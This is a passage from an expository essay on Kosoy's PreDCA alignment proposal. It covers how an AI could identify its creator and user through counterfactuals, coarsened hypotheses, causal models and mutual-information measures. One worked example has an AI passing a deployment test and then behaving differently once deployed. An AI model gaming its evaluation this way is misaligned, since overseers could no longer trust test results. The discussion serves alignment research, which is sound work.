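Kosoy's remaining reply is the most promising. Ada's decision may depend on how G will behave, in which case both outcomes are still open because G's behaviour is still open. Kosoy compared this to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A very reliable predictor offers you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take both or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The contents can no longer change, so taking both seems to gain you $1,000 either way. Yet people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

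If the predictor is perfect, a hypothesis in Kosoy's theory contains only possibilities in which the prediction matches the agent's policy. When the agent supposes that it takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty in every remaining possibility, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

Now suppose Ada tests G and deploys it only if it passes. G outputs T on the test and D after deployment, and it passes if T = 1.

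| T | D | Ada's decision | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refrain | failed |
| 0 | 1 | refrain | failed |
| 1 | 0 | deploy | passed, then 0 |
| 1 | 1 | deploy | passed, then 1 |

If G plans to pass and then output 1, only the last row remains and the plan scores 10. If G plans to fail, the first two rows remain and the plan scores 2. The score now depends on G's plan, so the ceiling no longer applies. The hypothesis also includes cases in which Ada refrains, even though it fixes her response to each test result.

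To test whether Ada is a precursor, G supposes that she refrains from deploying it whatever the result. G must check this policy only against situations that she actually meets. Otherwise it would also delete the first two rows, because even there she would have deployed G if it had passed. Kosoy and Appel tentatively use the same lenient rule for an agent's own policy, so that the agent is not responsible for copies of itself with false memories. Under this rule the first two rows remain. The record in those rows doesn't depend on D, so the part of G's program that produces D is not running, and Ada seems to be a precursor.

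But the record does depend on T. Under the bridge transform, G counts as running on the test even if Ada never deploys it, and this hypothesis already fixes that she carries out the test. Kosoy's definition depends on whether G's source code runs at all, so strictly speaking Ada could not have prevented G from running. The definition could instead depend on whether G runs on particular inputs, because Kosoy and Appel treat G's response to each history as a separate computation. But if Ada could predict everything G would do as well as Newcomb's predictor could, her prediction would itself count as running all of G.

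A more serious objection is that the reply also makes bystanders qualify. Say Ben watches the test, cheers if G passes and sighs if it fails. To suppose that he sighs whatever the result, G deletes the last two rows, where he cheers. G is absent after the test in both remaining rows, so Ben qualifies by the same reasoning as Ada. In the table, his reaction matches the test result exactly as her decision does, so deleting rows can't show that the deployment depends on her decision and not on his sigh.

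The reply also works only if the creator cares how G will behave. If Ada launches every program that compiles, her decision doesn't depend on G's outputs, so a hypothesis that describes her accurately will again fix her decision.

### Overriding Ada's choice

Setting variables in structural equations, as we did earlier, is Judea Pearl's method of intervention, and it does distinguish Ada from Ben. Let t = 1 if G passes the test, a = 1 if Ada deploys it, c = 1 if Ben cheers and g = 1 if G runs after the test. The equations are

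a = t, c = t and g = a,

and in fact all four variables are 1. Setting a to 0 makes g = 0. Setting c to 0 leaves t, a and g at 1, so Ben's silence would have changed nothing.

The method works even when G is certain that Ada deployed it, because an intervention overrides the equation that made her do so. To test a whole policy, G would replace her equation with a different rule. But it needs the equations themselves, and a list of possibilities doesn't determine them. Suppose Ada waits for Ben's cheer before she acts, so that

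c = t, a = c and g = a.

These equations allow the same combinations of values as the earlier ones, but under them Ben's silence would have prevented G's creation. G might learn which system is correct from what happened on a Friday when Ben was ill. Its hypothesis would then have to include the direction of influence as well as the facts.

This makes Pearl's method circular as a way of finding causes from scratch. Glynn discusses a similar feature of James Woodward's theory of causation, which also relies on interventions. An intervention is itself a causal notion, so the theory cannot explain causation in non-causal terms. Glynn argues that small miracles would give the same advantages without assuming causation.

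The idea of a small miracle comes from David Lewis. To find out what would have happened if Ada had refrained, we consider a world that matches ours exactly until shortly before her decision. A slight violation of our laws of nature then makes a few of her neurons fire differently, and afterwards everything obeys the laws again. She leaves the switch alone and G doesn't run. If the miracle instead stops Ben just before he cheers, Ada's decision stays the same unless she was waiting for him.

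To identify the relevant miraculous world, Lewis ranks avoiding large, widespread violations of law first, maximizing the region of exact match second, and avoiding small violations third. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. This ranking handles the awkward case where Ada refrains but a second miracle sends a spark through the switch and starts G anyway. That world looks more like ours, but Ada remembers refraining, so the match is only approximate and doesn't justify another violation.

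The size of the miracle still matters for Ada. If it only makes her finger miss the switch, she still wants to run G and will probably try again a second later. G's program would then run, and the delay makes no difference to the precursor test. G therefore has to suppose that she refrains all evening. This takes either a series of small miracles or an earlier miracle that changes her mind, and G would need to determine which preserves more of the actual world.

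Chance events also cause trouble. Suppose Ada starts G, and Ben then tosses a coin to decide whether he would have started it if she hadn't. It lands tails, so he wouldn't have. Many people would hold that result fixed when they ask what would have happened without Ada. Lewis admitted that he didn't know what to make of a similar case, in which someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. If G can't hold the toss fixed, it can't conclude that Ada would have prevented its creation just by not starting it.

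To use Lewis's method, G would have to separate laws from particular facts in each hypothesis, then measure how large the violations of the laws are and how far the facts match. Kosoy's hypotheses needn't separate laws from facts. Critics of Lewis also doubt that anyone can combine the different respects of similarity properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) mentions Michael Morreau's formal argument that this can't be done, which is based on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining voters' preferences.

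### Can we do without miracles?

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the underlying puzzle as four plausible claims that can't all be true if the laws are deterministic. Applied to Ada, they are:

- If she had refrained, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- If she had refrained, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
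- If she had refrained, something would have been different.
- Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

Deterministic laws and the actual initial conditions together imply everything that happened, including Ada's decision. The first, second and fourth claims therefore imply that nothing would have been different. Lewis gives up the claim about laws. Cian Dorr gives up the one about initial conditions, so in his view the universe would have started slightly differently if Ada had refrained. Gallow gives up the last claim.

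Part of his motivation comes from a pair of bets. Suppose you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take *a*. But if choosing differently would have involved a miracle, someone who takes *a* must believe that *b* would have paid $11. Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act that would have the best results, so they should take *b*. A similar bet on the initial conditions raises a problem for Dorr's view. These bets don't matter much for the precursor test, because G only needs to know whether its program would have run.

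Gallow evaluates counterfactuals with causal models like Pearl's and adds conditions for when a model is correct. The variables must be distinct, so that every combination of their values is possible. Each equation must hold in all nearby worlds, meaning those not too different from ours, where the variables take various values. The model must also include any influence its variables have on one another. For g = a to be correct, G must stay off in nearby worlds where Ada refrains and run in those where she presses the switch in slightly different ways. If the switch is so worn that it works only at one exact angle, the equation is wrong and the model needs a variable for the angle.

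One correct model can show that the laws would still have held if Ada had refrained, and another can show that the initial conditions would have been the same. No correct model can contain the laws, the initial conditions and Ada's choice together, because the laws and initial conditions already determine her choice. If G's hypothesis describes all three, G would have to work from a smaller model. To check that this model is correct, G would still need nearby worlds in which Ada refrains, and the hypothesis doesn't supply any. Gallow's account therefore changes what G may conclude from such worlds but doesn't give G a way to find them.

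*Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (Schwarz, 2023) raises eleven objections, one of which could make people born after G count as its precursors. Suppose the laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, Ada starts G if the constant is 1, and a child born years later declines to bet that G never ran, whereas if it is 0, nobody starts G and the child takes the bet. We can build a model that includes the fact that *some* law of this form holds without exceptions, but not the value of the constant. If we hold that fact and the initial conditions fixed and suppose that the child bets, then the constant is 0, so G never ran and the child wins.

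Schwarz's own example uses a different past event but has the same structure. In the comments, Gallow first denied that the model met his conditions, then conceded that it did. He blamed the way he had simplified his earlier theory, which also requires an equation to stay correct in the worlds we reach by changing its variables. Schwarz found this requirement strange because a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure from ours. He also objected that two correct models of parts of one world ought to combine into a larger correct model. Gallow accepts that some of his correct models can't be combined this way, at least with the kinds of model now in use.

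### Rewinding to an open choice

People often reason about a different choice by going back to when the choice could have gone either way. Fernandes (2024), in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, makes this a method. We find the latest time at which the event and its absence both had probabilities as close to 0.5 as possible. We then suppose that the event happened, or didn't, and calculate the probability of the result given everything up to that time.

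This works under deterministic laws because the calculation keeps only the large-scale history fixed. Many arrangements of particles fit that history, and some of them lead Ada to refrain. Suppose that at three o'clock on Friday she was still undecided. If G had only a 2% chance of running given that she refrained, then roughly speaking, it would not have run if she had refrained. The calculation requires the laws, the large-scale history and a probability distribution over the particle arrangements, but no miracle. A hypothesis that uses Knightian uncertainty in place of that distribution won't provide the necessary probabilities.

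The method is less helpful if Ada had been determined to build G for ten years. G might have to start from a time before that, when she could easily have become a vet. Many things besides her decision could have gone differently since then. Perhaps in most of those histories she doesn't build G because her company never existed, in which case Ben could not have built G either. We then learn little from G's absence about what Ada could have prevented on Friday.

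Fernandes warns that her counterfactuals don't reliably show what people control. In her example, you swat whenever you see a fly and never otherwise. If you had not decided to swat, there would have been no fly, because your decision was last open before the fly appeared. Ben's cheer has the same structure. Supposing that he stayed silent may take G back to before the test, and G fails in most of the histories where he stays silent, which would make him a precursor again.

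She therefore recommends a separate relation for control, based on what people can make more probable by deciding, given the evidence they have as they deliberate. On Friday afternoon, Ada could have made it much less likely that G would run by deciding to refrain. Once Ben has seen that G passed, deciding to stay silent doesn't make its deployment any less likely. This relation gives the right answers for both and requires no miracle. However, G would have to reconstruct what each person knew at the time, including what they knew about their own desires.

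### When the AI knows the decision procedure

So far, a different choice has conflicted only with the physical facts. The difficulty is greater if G knows Ada's decision procedure exactly and calculates that it outputs *build* in Friday's situation. It is then as impossible for that program to output *refrain* on that input as it is for 7 × 9 to equal 42. A small miracle could still stop Ada's hand, but the world would then no longer be running her program correctly, and what the program returns would be unchanged. Kosoy's test is about the program because she identifies agents with programs.

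Standard theories treat every counterfactual with an impossible supposition as true, because there is no possible world where the supposition is true and the result is false. This brings back the convention that let the shepherd qualify. Other philosophers allow some of these counterfactuals to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician, but false that he would have ended world hunger. One approach adds impossible worlds, but it must also specify which impossible world is closest to ours.

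Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak suggest that such a supposition may change what its words mean, so that it describes something possible after all. For G, this might mean supposing that a different program was in Ada's place. That supposition is coherent and gives a sensible answer, since a program that refrained would not have started G. But G would then be testing what someone in Ada's position could have done, so it would first need a definition of that position that doesn't rely on her program.

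Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses can contain false outputs only because G hasn't calculated the true ones. With exact knowledge, the hypotheses can't contain false outputs, and Ada's program counts as running whether or not anyone like her exists. Similarly, Kosoy said in the discussion of their article that the universe is always running 2 + 2.

G could treat her output as unknown, but it would still have to decide which other mathematical facts change with it. Nisan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, illustrates the choice with a coin. Suppose you guess heads and the coin lands tails. If you had guessed tails, the coin would presumably still have landed tails. But we could instead hold fixed the fact that your guess and the coin disagree, and then the coin would have landed heads. With a real coin, we know from a causal model to hold the coin's result fixed. For mathematical facts, Nisan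 writes, we have only joint probabilities, which don't favour either choice.

The same ambiguity can decide whether Ada is a precursor. Suppose G also knows Ben's program exactly, and that program outputs *do nothing*. G then considers what would happen if Ada's program output *refrain*. If G holds Ben's output fixed, nobody starts G, so Ada is a precursor. If G instead holds fixed that exactly one of the two programs starts it, Ben's output changes and G runs anyway, so Ada is not a precursor. One of Nisan's readers proposed holding the simpler fact fixed, but acknowledged that ordering facts by simplicity is partly arbitrary.

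G is unlikely to know a living person's decision procedure this well. It could more easily know the procedure of an earlier AI whose code it can read, but failing to detect that AI would matter little because PreDCA treats earlier AIs as irrelevant. An uploaded human would be more troubling. A complete copy of Ada's mind would be the best possible evidence about her goals, but if G ran the copy on Friday's situation, it would lose the uncertainty about her choice that it needs to recognise her as its creator.

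## Can a coarser model restore the creator's alternatives?

Kosoy suggested letting G consult vaguer hypotheses alongside the one that fixes Ada's choice. A *coarsening* of a hypothesis Θ is a hypothesis Θ′ that allows everything Θ allows and more (Θ ⊆ Θ′). For example, "Ada or Ben built G" is a coarsening of "Ada built G". G would search the coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe than Θ for one that leaves G's creation open. Kosoy called a supposition tested this way a *soft counterfactual*.

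If Θ is true, so is every coarsening of it, so G can use a coarsening without believing anything false. Any observation that refuted a coarsening would also refute Θ, so G can't use observations to choose between the coarsenings of a hypothesis it already accepts. In Kosoy's proposal, that choice has to be based on simplicity.

### Three ways to fill in the missing rows

The hypothesis that caused the trouble had two rows. Ada builds G in both, and the record is 0 in one and 1 in the other, matching G's output. A coarsening must keep these two rows and may add any others. Ada has two possible outputs, G has two, and there are three possible records, which makes twelve possible rows, so there are ten that a coarsening could add.

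| Coarsening | Description | Rows it adds | Does G run if Ada refrains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blank* | The record shows G's output if Ada builds G, and is blank otherwise | *refrain* with a blank record, for either output of G | no |
| *Anyway* | The record shows G's output | *refrain* with a record of G's output | yes |
| *Anything* | No restrictions | all ten | unsettled |

*Blank* brings back the original four-row world, so Ada is a precursor. Under *Anyway*, G runs whatever she does, so she isn't.

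Adding a second entry to the record, for what Ada decided, removes one possible reason to reject *Anyway*, which is that Ada's own program doesn't run in it. Without that entry, a record of 0 can appear whether she builds or refrains, so nothing in that world depends on her. Once the entry is added, both programs run, and G still runs without her.

*Anything* shows that the definition of a precursor needs another condition. This coarsening is a larger version of the vaguest hypothesis in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, so G doesn't run under the 2025 transform and isn't guaranteed to run under the original one. G is therefore missing whether Ada builds it or refrains. Kosoy's definition requires only that G is missing under some policy, so Ada counts as a precursor, and so does everybody else in the original hypothesis. To prevent this, we can also require that G runs in the coarsening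 if the person acts as they actually did. *Anything* then doesn't make anyone a precursor.

Simplicity favours the wrong coarsenings here. *Anything* has the shortest description, followed by *Anyway*, which is the original hypothesis with "Ada builds G" removed. *Blank* has the longest, because its description must specify what happens in each case. A loose limit on complexity would admit all three, and tightening it would exclude *Blank* first.

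### When simplicity gives the right answer

But this world is unusually small, and G has only its own case to learn from. Suppose instead that G's model covers a thousand programs at Ada's company. Staff launched 600 of them, and the other 400 never ran. A short rule, "a program runs if and only if somebody launches it", fits all thousand, so a good hypothesis will consist of that rule and a list of who launched what.

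If we strike out "Ada launched G", the rule still applies. G doesn't run unless somebody launches it, as in *Blank*. To get *Anyway*, we have to add an exception under which G runs regardless. If the exception takes 40 bits to state, *Anyway* has about a trillionth of the weight of *Blank*. The 400 programs that never ran are indirect evidence about what would have happened without Ada, because they support the rule that makes *Blank* the simpler coarsening. This seems to be the best argument for Kosoy's repair, because a prior that favours short hypotheses will usually lead G to ones built from general rules.

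The argument is harder to apply to a hypothesis that consists of deterministic laws of physics and an exact starting state. The easiest way to make such a hypothesis vaguer is to leave out the starting state. That leaves Ada's choice open, but also whether she was ever born. In some of the histories where Ada doesn't launch G, Ben does, and in others the Earth never formed. If the test requires G to be absent from all of these histories, Ada fails it, but if one is enough, everyone alive passes.

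To make only Ada's choice open, G would have to keep the starting state and add histories in which she refrains despite it. Each of these histories contains a small miracle, like the ones Lewis used, and the coarsening has to specify where the miracle may happen. We supposed earlier that it takes 300 bits to pick out Ada's decision in the language of physics, so "not much more complex" would have to allow a coarsening 300 bits longer than the original.

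### Is one coarsening enough?

Suppose a person counts as a precursor if at least one sufficiently simple coarsening supports their claim. The shepherd from earlier whistled a certain tune on Friday. We can form a proper coarsening of G's hypothesis by keeping all its possibilities and adding some in which he whistles a different tune and the record is blank. No observation counts against this coarsening, because he never whistled the other tune. Under it, he could have prevented G by whistling differently.

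We can construct such a coarsening for any agent whose choice the hypothesis fixes. If Ada refrains, each of G's two outputs can go with any non-empty selection from the three records, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 ways to fill in the missing cases. G doesn't run in 7 of them, runs in 12, and may or may not run in the other 30. The counts are the same for the shepherd's other tune, so only the lengths of the descriptions, and not the list of rows, can distinguish him from Ada.

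A fixed limit on length may not distinguish Ada from the shepherd either. Suppose that permitting a miracle in Ada's decision takes 300 extra bits. The shepherd is easier to locate because he lives alone on a bare hill, so permitting a different tune takes only 250. His tune wouldn't affect G under the ordinary laws, so the coarsening needs another 40 bits to make G disappear when he changes it, for a total of 290. Any limit high enough to admit Ada would therefore also admit the shepherd.

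Comparing coarsenings that open the same person's choice works better. For the shepherd, the simplest one leaves G running and is 40 bits shorter than the one that removes G. For Ada, the simplest one removes G, and keeping it running takes extra bits. The comparison depends on which result takes fewer bits to describe for each person, not on how many bits it takes to describe the person.

### Weighing all the coarsenings

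Kosoy's later version allows this comparison. G would use all the coarsenings of Θ in its simplicity prior, giving longer ones less weight, instead of searching for one suitable coarsening. G could then suppose that Ada refrains throughout this mixture and measure how much less often G would run.

Suppose the three coarsenings in the table had weights of 0.9 for *Anything*, 0.08 for *Blank* and 0.02 for *Anyway*. If Ada builds, *Blank* and *Anyway* both guarantee that G runs, and their weights total 0.10. If she refrains, only *Anyway* guarantees it, with a weight of 0.02. Her choice therefore makes a difference of 0.08.

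That number is small mainly because *Anything* takes up most of the weight. If *Anything* had 0.999 and the other two kept their proportions, Ada's difference would fall to 0.0008 although nothing about her role had changed. G can correct for this by dividing the difference by the weight that guarantees G when she builds:

(0.10 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.8.

This ratio is the share of informative coarsenings that make Ada necessary, and *Anything* drops out of it. G still needs a threshold. If the gap is 40 bits in Ada's favour and 40 bits against the shepherd, her share is almost 1 and his is about a trillionth, so nearly any threshold will do. The threshold matters when the descriptions have similar lengths, for instance because G was launched by an unusual method that no general rule covers.

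In such cases, the language in which G writes its descriptions matters too. Changing the language can make one description longer and another shorter, but only by up to a fixed number of bits. In ordinary learning, evidence eventually outweighs this effect, but here it never does, because every coarsening fits any evidence the original fits. If a different language made *Blank* ten bits longer relative to *Anyway*, the odds would go from 4 to 1 in favour of *Blank* to 256 to 1 against it, and Ada's share would fall from 0.8 to about 0.004.

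In practice, the designers would choose the language and the threshold, and would therefore have some influence over whom G serves. They could calibrate both on programs whose origins are well documented, keeping the settings that identify the people everyone agrees launched those programs. The design would then rely on human judgments about who created what, even if the definition never mentions those judgments.

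G also has to do the steps in the right order. Take *Anyway* and a reversed version of it in which, if Ada refrains, the record shows 1 when G outputs 0 and 0 when G outputs 1. Under either hypothesis, the record reveals G's output, so G runs without Ada. But if G mixes the two hypotheses half and half and then supposes that Ada refrains, the mixture allows the record to be an even chance of 0 or 1 whatever G outputs. The record then needn't reveal anything about G, and nothing guarantees that G runs, so Ada would pass even though she fails under each hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel give a similar example of how mixing can lose information. They apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis in an agent's prior before combining them, and G could do the same with its coarsenings.

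A coarser model might also help when G has calculated exactly what Ada's program outputs, because G can consult a hypothesis that leaves out the result. But G would still have to decide which other mathematical facts to leave out, so a coarser hypothesis doesn't resolve the ambiguity in Nisan's example of the guess and the coin.

### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy also sketched a way to find causal relations between programs without supposing that anybody acts differently. G would use the bridge transform to check whether certain programs are running, treat those facts as the physical world, and apply the transform again. The second application should show which programs affect whether the chosen ones run.

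In the four-row world, the first application gives these facts about G:

| Ada's output | G's output | Outputs of G that the record leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| build | 0 | 0 only |
| build | 1 | 1 only |
| refrain | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| refrain | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The last column now represents the physical world. "0 only" and "1 only" appear only when Ada builds, and "0 or 1" only when she refrains. The column therefore fixes her output, so she counts as affecting whether G runs. If the hypothesis also included the shepherd and allowed him to whistle either tune in every row, the column would not fix his output, so he would not count as affecting it. As a check on the idea, Kosoy pointed to a theorem in her article with Appel. If we choose all programs instead of just G, the second application returns the ones that are running.

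The example depends on the 2025 transform. The original transform never rules out that a program is running, so it also allows "0 only" and "1 only" when Ada refrains. Those entries would be compatible with either choice, and nothing would guarantee that Ada affects G. Kosoy made the suggestion before the 2025 transform existed, but it seems to work well with that transform.

The first application produces facts about all programs jointly, and Kosoy said she wasn't sure which of two natural ways to extract the facts about G was correct. Suppose the only trace of G is a light that shows whether its output matches that of a checking program, X. If the light shows a match, the outputs could both be 0 or both be 1. Under the first method, we consider G alone. Either output is possible, so G doesn't count as running. Under the second, we take X's actual output as given, say 0. G's output must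 then also be 0, so G counts as running. If Ada refrains, the light stays off and G doesn't count as running under either method, so her choice affects G only under the second. The second method seems closer to common sense, since comparing two outputs requires both of them.

Even with that settled, the repeated transform wouldn't solve the problem of a fixed choice. If the hypothesis contains only the two *build* rows, then every fact about G goes with *build*, and Ada counts as affecting G. But anything else the hypothesis fixes passes the same test, including the shepherd's actual tune and the result of 7 × 9. G would first need a coarsening that leaves the right choices open, so this method adds to soft counterfactuals rather than replacing them.

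It also detects a broader relation than the ability to prevent G. G computes its response to each history separately, so a customer who types a question affects which of those computations run. G could leave the customer out by considering only its response to its first input. That restriction still doesn't exclude a bystander like Ben when his cheers and sighs match Ada's decision in every row.

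### What a causal model would add

Unlike a list of possibilities, a causal model shows the direction of influence. Researchers in *causal abstraction* study when a less detailed causal model is an acceptable substitute for a more detailed one.

The usual requirement is that intervening and summarising give the same result in either order. Let M be a detailed model of Ada's office, M′ a simple model with the equation g = a, τ the rule that translates detailed states into simple ones, and ω the rule that translates interventions. For every intervention i that we care about, we need

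τ(result of i in M) = result of ω(i) in M′.

Suppose i makes Ada leave the building before she touches the switch. In M, the machine stays off, which τ translates as g = 0. In M′, setting a to 0 also gives g = 0, so the two models agree. A simple model corresponding to *Anyway* fails, because it gives g = 1 in this case. The requirement can also show that a variable is too vague. If "Ada refrains" covers both going home and telling Ben to start G for her, G stays off in one case and runs in the other. No equation for g in terms of a can then be right, so M′ needs another variable.

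Kosoy and Appel prove a related result about two hypotheses that describe the same world in different detail, such as one about atoms and one about everyday objects. If the atoms depend on the results of computations only through the everyday objects, both hypotheses imply that the same programs run. Causal abstraction, unlike their theorem, covers what would happen if Ada acted differently.

The drawback is that G needs the detailed causal model before it can check the simple one. If G can override Ada's decision in the detailed model, it can already test her there. Abstraction would still be useful because G could never calculate the effects of a choice atom by atom, and it would need some assurance that a model with a few variables gives the same answer. Abstraction would also limit how far designers could influence the result by choosing convenient variables, but they would keep some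 influence because several faithful models can divide the same events differently, as with the two servers Ada's installation could have used.

Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allows an equation to give a set of possible values instead of a single value. Suppose that G's best model of the test is a = t and g = a, so that Ada deploys G if and only if it passes. A looser version is

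a ∈ {0, 1} and g = a,

where Ada may do either whatever the test shows. This doesn't require physics itself to be random. Beckers points out that the world could be deterministic even if the variables in a model do not settle one another's values. Ada's choice can therefore be open given the test result although the particles in her brain determine it.

The paper defines one model as a *refinement* of another if both have the same variables and the same arrows of influence, and each equation in the refinement allows only values that the other model's equation allows. Reversing this definition gives a much stricter kind of coarsening than Kosoy's. Loosening Ada's equation and leaving G's alone gives the equivalent of *Blank*. We can't obtain *Anyway*, because G's original equation gives g = 0 when a = 0, and every looser version must still allow G not to run in that case. The shepherd's coarsening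 is also unavailable, because it needs an arrow from his tune to G and the original has none. Neither exclusion requires comparing description lengths.

G can suppose that Ada refrained without loosening her equation, since an intervention replaces the equation anyway. Open equations help because G needn't assume what everyone else would have done. Beckers gives the example of a patient who received no treatment and did not recover. A deterministic model must contain a hidden fact that settles whether treatment would have cured her, whereas a nondeterministic model can allow both outcomes. Similarly, if G doesn't know whether Ben would have stepped in, it can conclude that it *might* not have run without Ada, but not that it *would* not have. The precursor test must therefore specify whether it requires "might not" or "would not".

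Beckers's method also handles our earlier case in which Ben's coin landed tails, so he would not have started G in Ada's place. The model allows either result, but when Beckers evaluates a counterfactual, he keeps what each equation actually produced from its actual inputs. The toss doesn't depend on Ada's choice, so it still lands tails when we suppose she refrained. Ben then does nothing and G doesn't run, so Ada could have prevented G from running just by refraining. If Ben tosses the coin only after seeing her refrain, there is no actual result to keep, and G might have run anyway. The same is true if G doesn't know how the coin landed and has to consider every result its model allows.

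*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that Beckers's counterfactuals, which hold the results of chance events fixed, would mislead anyone who used them to choose a policy. In its example, a coin lands heads and so prevents a suicidal declaration of war. If we hold that result fixed, tossing a coin looks like a good way to settle relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. The objection has less force against the precursor test, which concerns a decision Ada has already made. When G chooses its own plan, however, it has to allow for a coin landing either way. It would therefore need one kind of counterfactual to find its creator and another to decide what to do for her.

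## How could the AI narrow its creators down to one user?

A coarser model may let G recognise that Ada could have prevented it, but G would then also recognise everyone else who could have. The chip maker could have refused to sell G's processors, and an official could have denied the data centre a permit. Ada also has up to 2,046 ancestors over ten generations, and any of them could have prevented G by staying childless. Kosoy recognised that the list could extend to every human who ever lived.

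To fix this, she proposed a second test that picks out the precursor with the closest causal connection to G. She added that PreDCA would then depend somewhat less on its classification step, which treats all humans alike.

### Measuring a connection in bits

G first works out whom it can affect. It supposes that it acts at random at some moment, and measures how much another agent's later observations would reveal about the action. The measure is *mutual information*. For an action X and an observation Y it is

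I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum covers every combination of an action x and an observation y. If the two are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), every logarithm is 0, and so is the total. One bit is what we learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

Suppose G prints eight random binary digits on Ada's terminal. There are 256 equally likely strings and she can read whichever one appears, so her observation contains log₂ 256 = 8 bits about G's action. Ben, in the next room, can't see the screen. The terminal beeps if the first digit is 1, but through the wall he gets this wrong 10% of the time. Each of the two correct combinations has a probability of 0.45 and each of the two mistaken ones 0.05, so

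I = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

An official in the capital hears nothing for a month and then receives a report that mentions the test only if all eight digits were 0. That happens one time in 256, so the report contains about 0.04 bits of information.

Bollt, Sun and Runge (2018), in *Introduction to Focus Issue*, note that mutual information can describe dependence very generally. But it does not separate influence from coincidence. If a clock makes G print a summary at noon and also sends Ben to lunch, records of the two events will share information even though neither affects the other. A statistical method that originated with the economist Clive Granger tests whether G's past behaviour improves predictions of Ben's, given Ben's own past and whatever else is on record. This method avoids mistaking the coincidence for influence if somebody recorded the clock. Kosoy's random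 action avoids the mistake even if nobody did, because the clock does not influence an action that G chooses at random.

The same measurement works in the other direction, with Ada acting at random and G observing. The difficulty with fixed choices returns, because a hypothesis may already contain every key Ada pressed in G's first hour. Some hypotheses also leave probabilities open. If G knows only that the wall lets Ben hear the beep correctly between 50% and 90% of the time, his mutual information could be anything from 0 to 0.53 bits, and Kosoy's outline doesn't specify which figure to use.

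### The nearest precursor

G can use these measurements to map two regions, which Kosoy calls causal cones. One contains every point in any agent's life that G can affect from the moment G starts. The other contains every point from which an agent can affect what G observes by some time t. An agent in both regions could have learned something from G and sent something back by time t. G begins with a small t, increases it, and selects the first precursor to appear in both regions.

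Ada can read the digits and press a key within 3 seconds, so she appears at t = 3 seconds. If the official reads his report after 30 days and his reply reaches G a day later, he appears at t = 31 days. Ada's great-grandparents died before G started, so G can't affect them and they never appear. Ada doesn't have to touch the keyboard, because the measurement depends on what G would have observed if she had acted at random.

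G also needs a minimum number of bits for a connection to count, because its processor slightly warms the building and so has a tiny effect on everyone inside. Kosoy saw that the two directions differ. Ada can see every symbol on the screen, so her observations should contain nearly all the information in G's actions, but G's sensors may not capture every nerve signal that leaves her brain. Suppose her random behaviour over a minute contains a million bits, of which the keyboard and camera pick up 100. A minimum close to a million bits would exclude her, while a very low one would admit Ben, who might hear the beep and bang on the wall within 2 seconds, a second faster than Ada.

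Kosoy therefore proposed fixing t at a value by which only the user should have appeared, and then comparing the strength of the connections. G raises the minimum until one agent is left. Since an agent drops out when the minimum passes the weaker of its two connections, we can write its strength as

S = min(I_out, I_in),

where I_out is what the agent learns about G's actions and I_in is what G learns about the agent's. Suppose t is one minute and G's microphone reliably picks up whether Ben bangs on the wall.

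| Agent | I_out | I_in | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 bits | 100 bits | 8 bits |
| Ben | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The official | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada now wins easily, and Ben's quick reactions no longer help him. The result might be different if G measured each connection as a share of everything the sender did. For example, the candidates might include a cleaning robot that counts as an agent and could have unplugged G. It can only stop or go, G's camera always shows which, and it hears the beep perfectly. Measured in bits, the robot's strength is 1, well below Ada's 8. Measured as shares, G captures all of the robot's behaviour and the robot receives an eighth of G's, while G captures only a ten-thousandth of Ada's. The robot would then beat Ada, 1/8 to 1/10,000, so counting in bits seems safer.

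### A short, tight loop

The 2023 version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, replaces the two regions with a simpler picture in which the AI starts running in a room with its user. She can see everything it prints, and a camera lets it see much of what she does. This creates a short, tight causal loop between them during the AI's early history, and the AI has no such loop with any other agent.

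Kosoy derives the loop from her theory of running programs, which treats a program's response to each input as a separate computation. If G prints 0, Ada sees a 0 and the world runs her program on that input. If G prints 1, the world runs her program on a 1 instead. G's output therefore determines which of Ada's computations run, and what she types determines which of G's run. The article gives no figures for how short or tight the loop must be, or for how long the early history lasts.

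Kosoy had also given up the contest between agents by then. In an exchange with Soto, she explained that every agent with a close enough connection would count as a user, and that G would discard any hypothesis with several users or none. Ben could displace Ada in a contest by being slightly better connected, but with a threshold he can only join her as a user. A small delay on Ada's line does no harm as long as she stays within the limit. The rule is partly a defence against imagined simulators who tamper with the loop.

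Discarding a hypothesis does far more damage if it is true than if it is false. Suppose G gives a weight of 0.97 to the hypothesis that Ada and Ben are both at the terminal, 0.02 to Ben being only a video recording, and 0.01 to Ada being one. G discards the first hypothesis because it contains two users, which raises the weights of the other two to two-thirds and one-third. G will then mostly serve Ada, but it will plan for a world in which Ben is a recording, which it had considered 98% likely to be false.

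Later notes renamed the protocol COSI but did not change these steps. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still used the old name when it described the protocol as a proposed solution to the alignment problem, and it did not revise how the protocol finds the user.

### Where Ada's past ends

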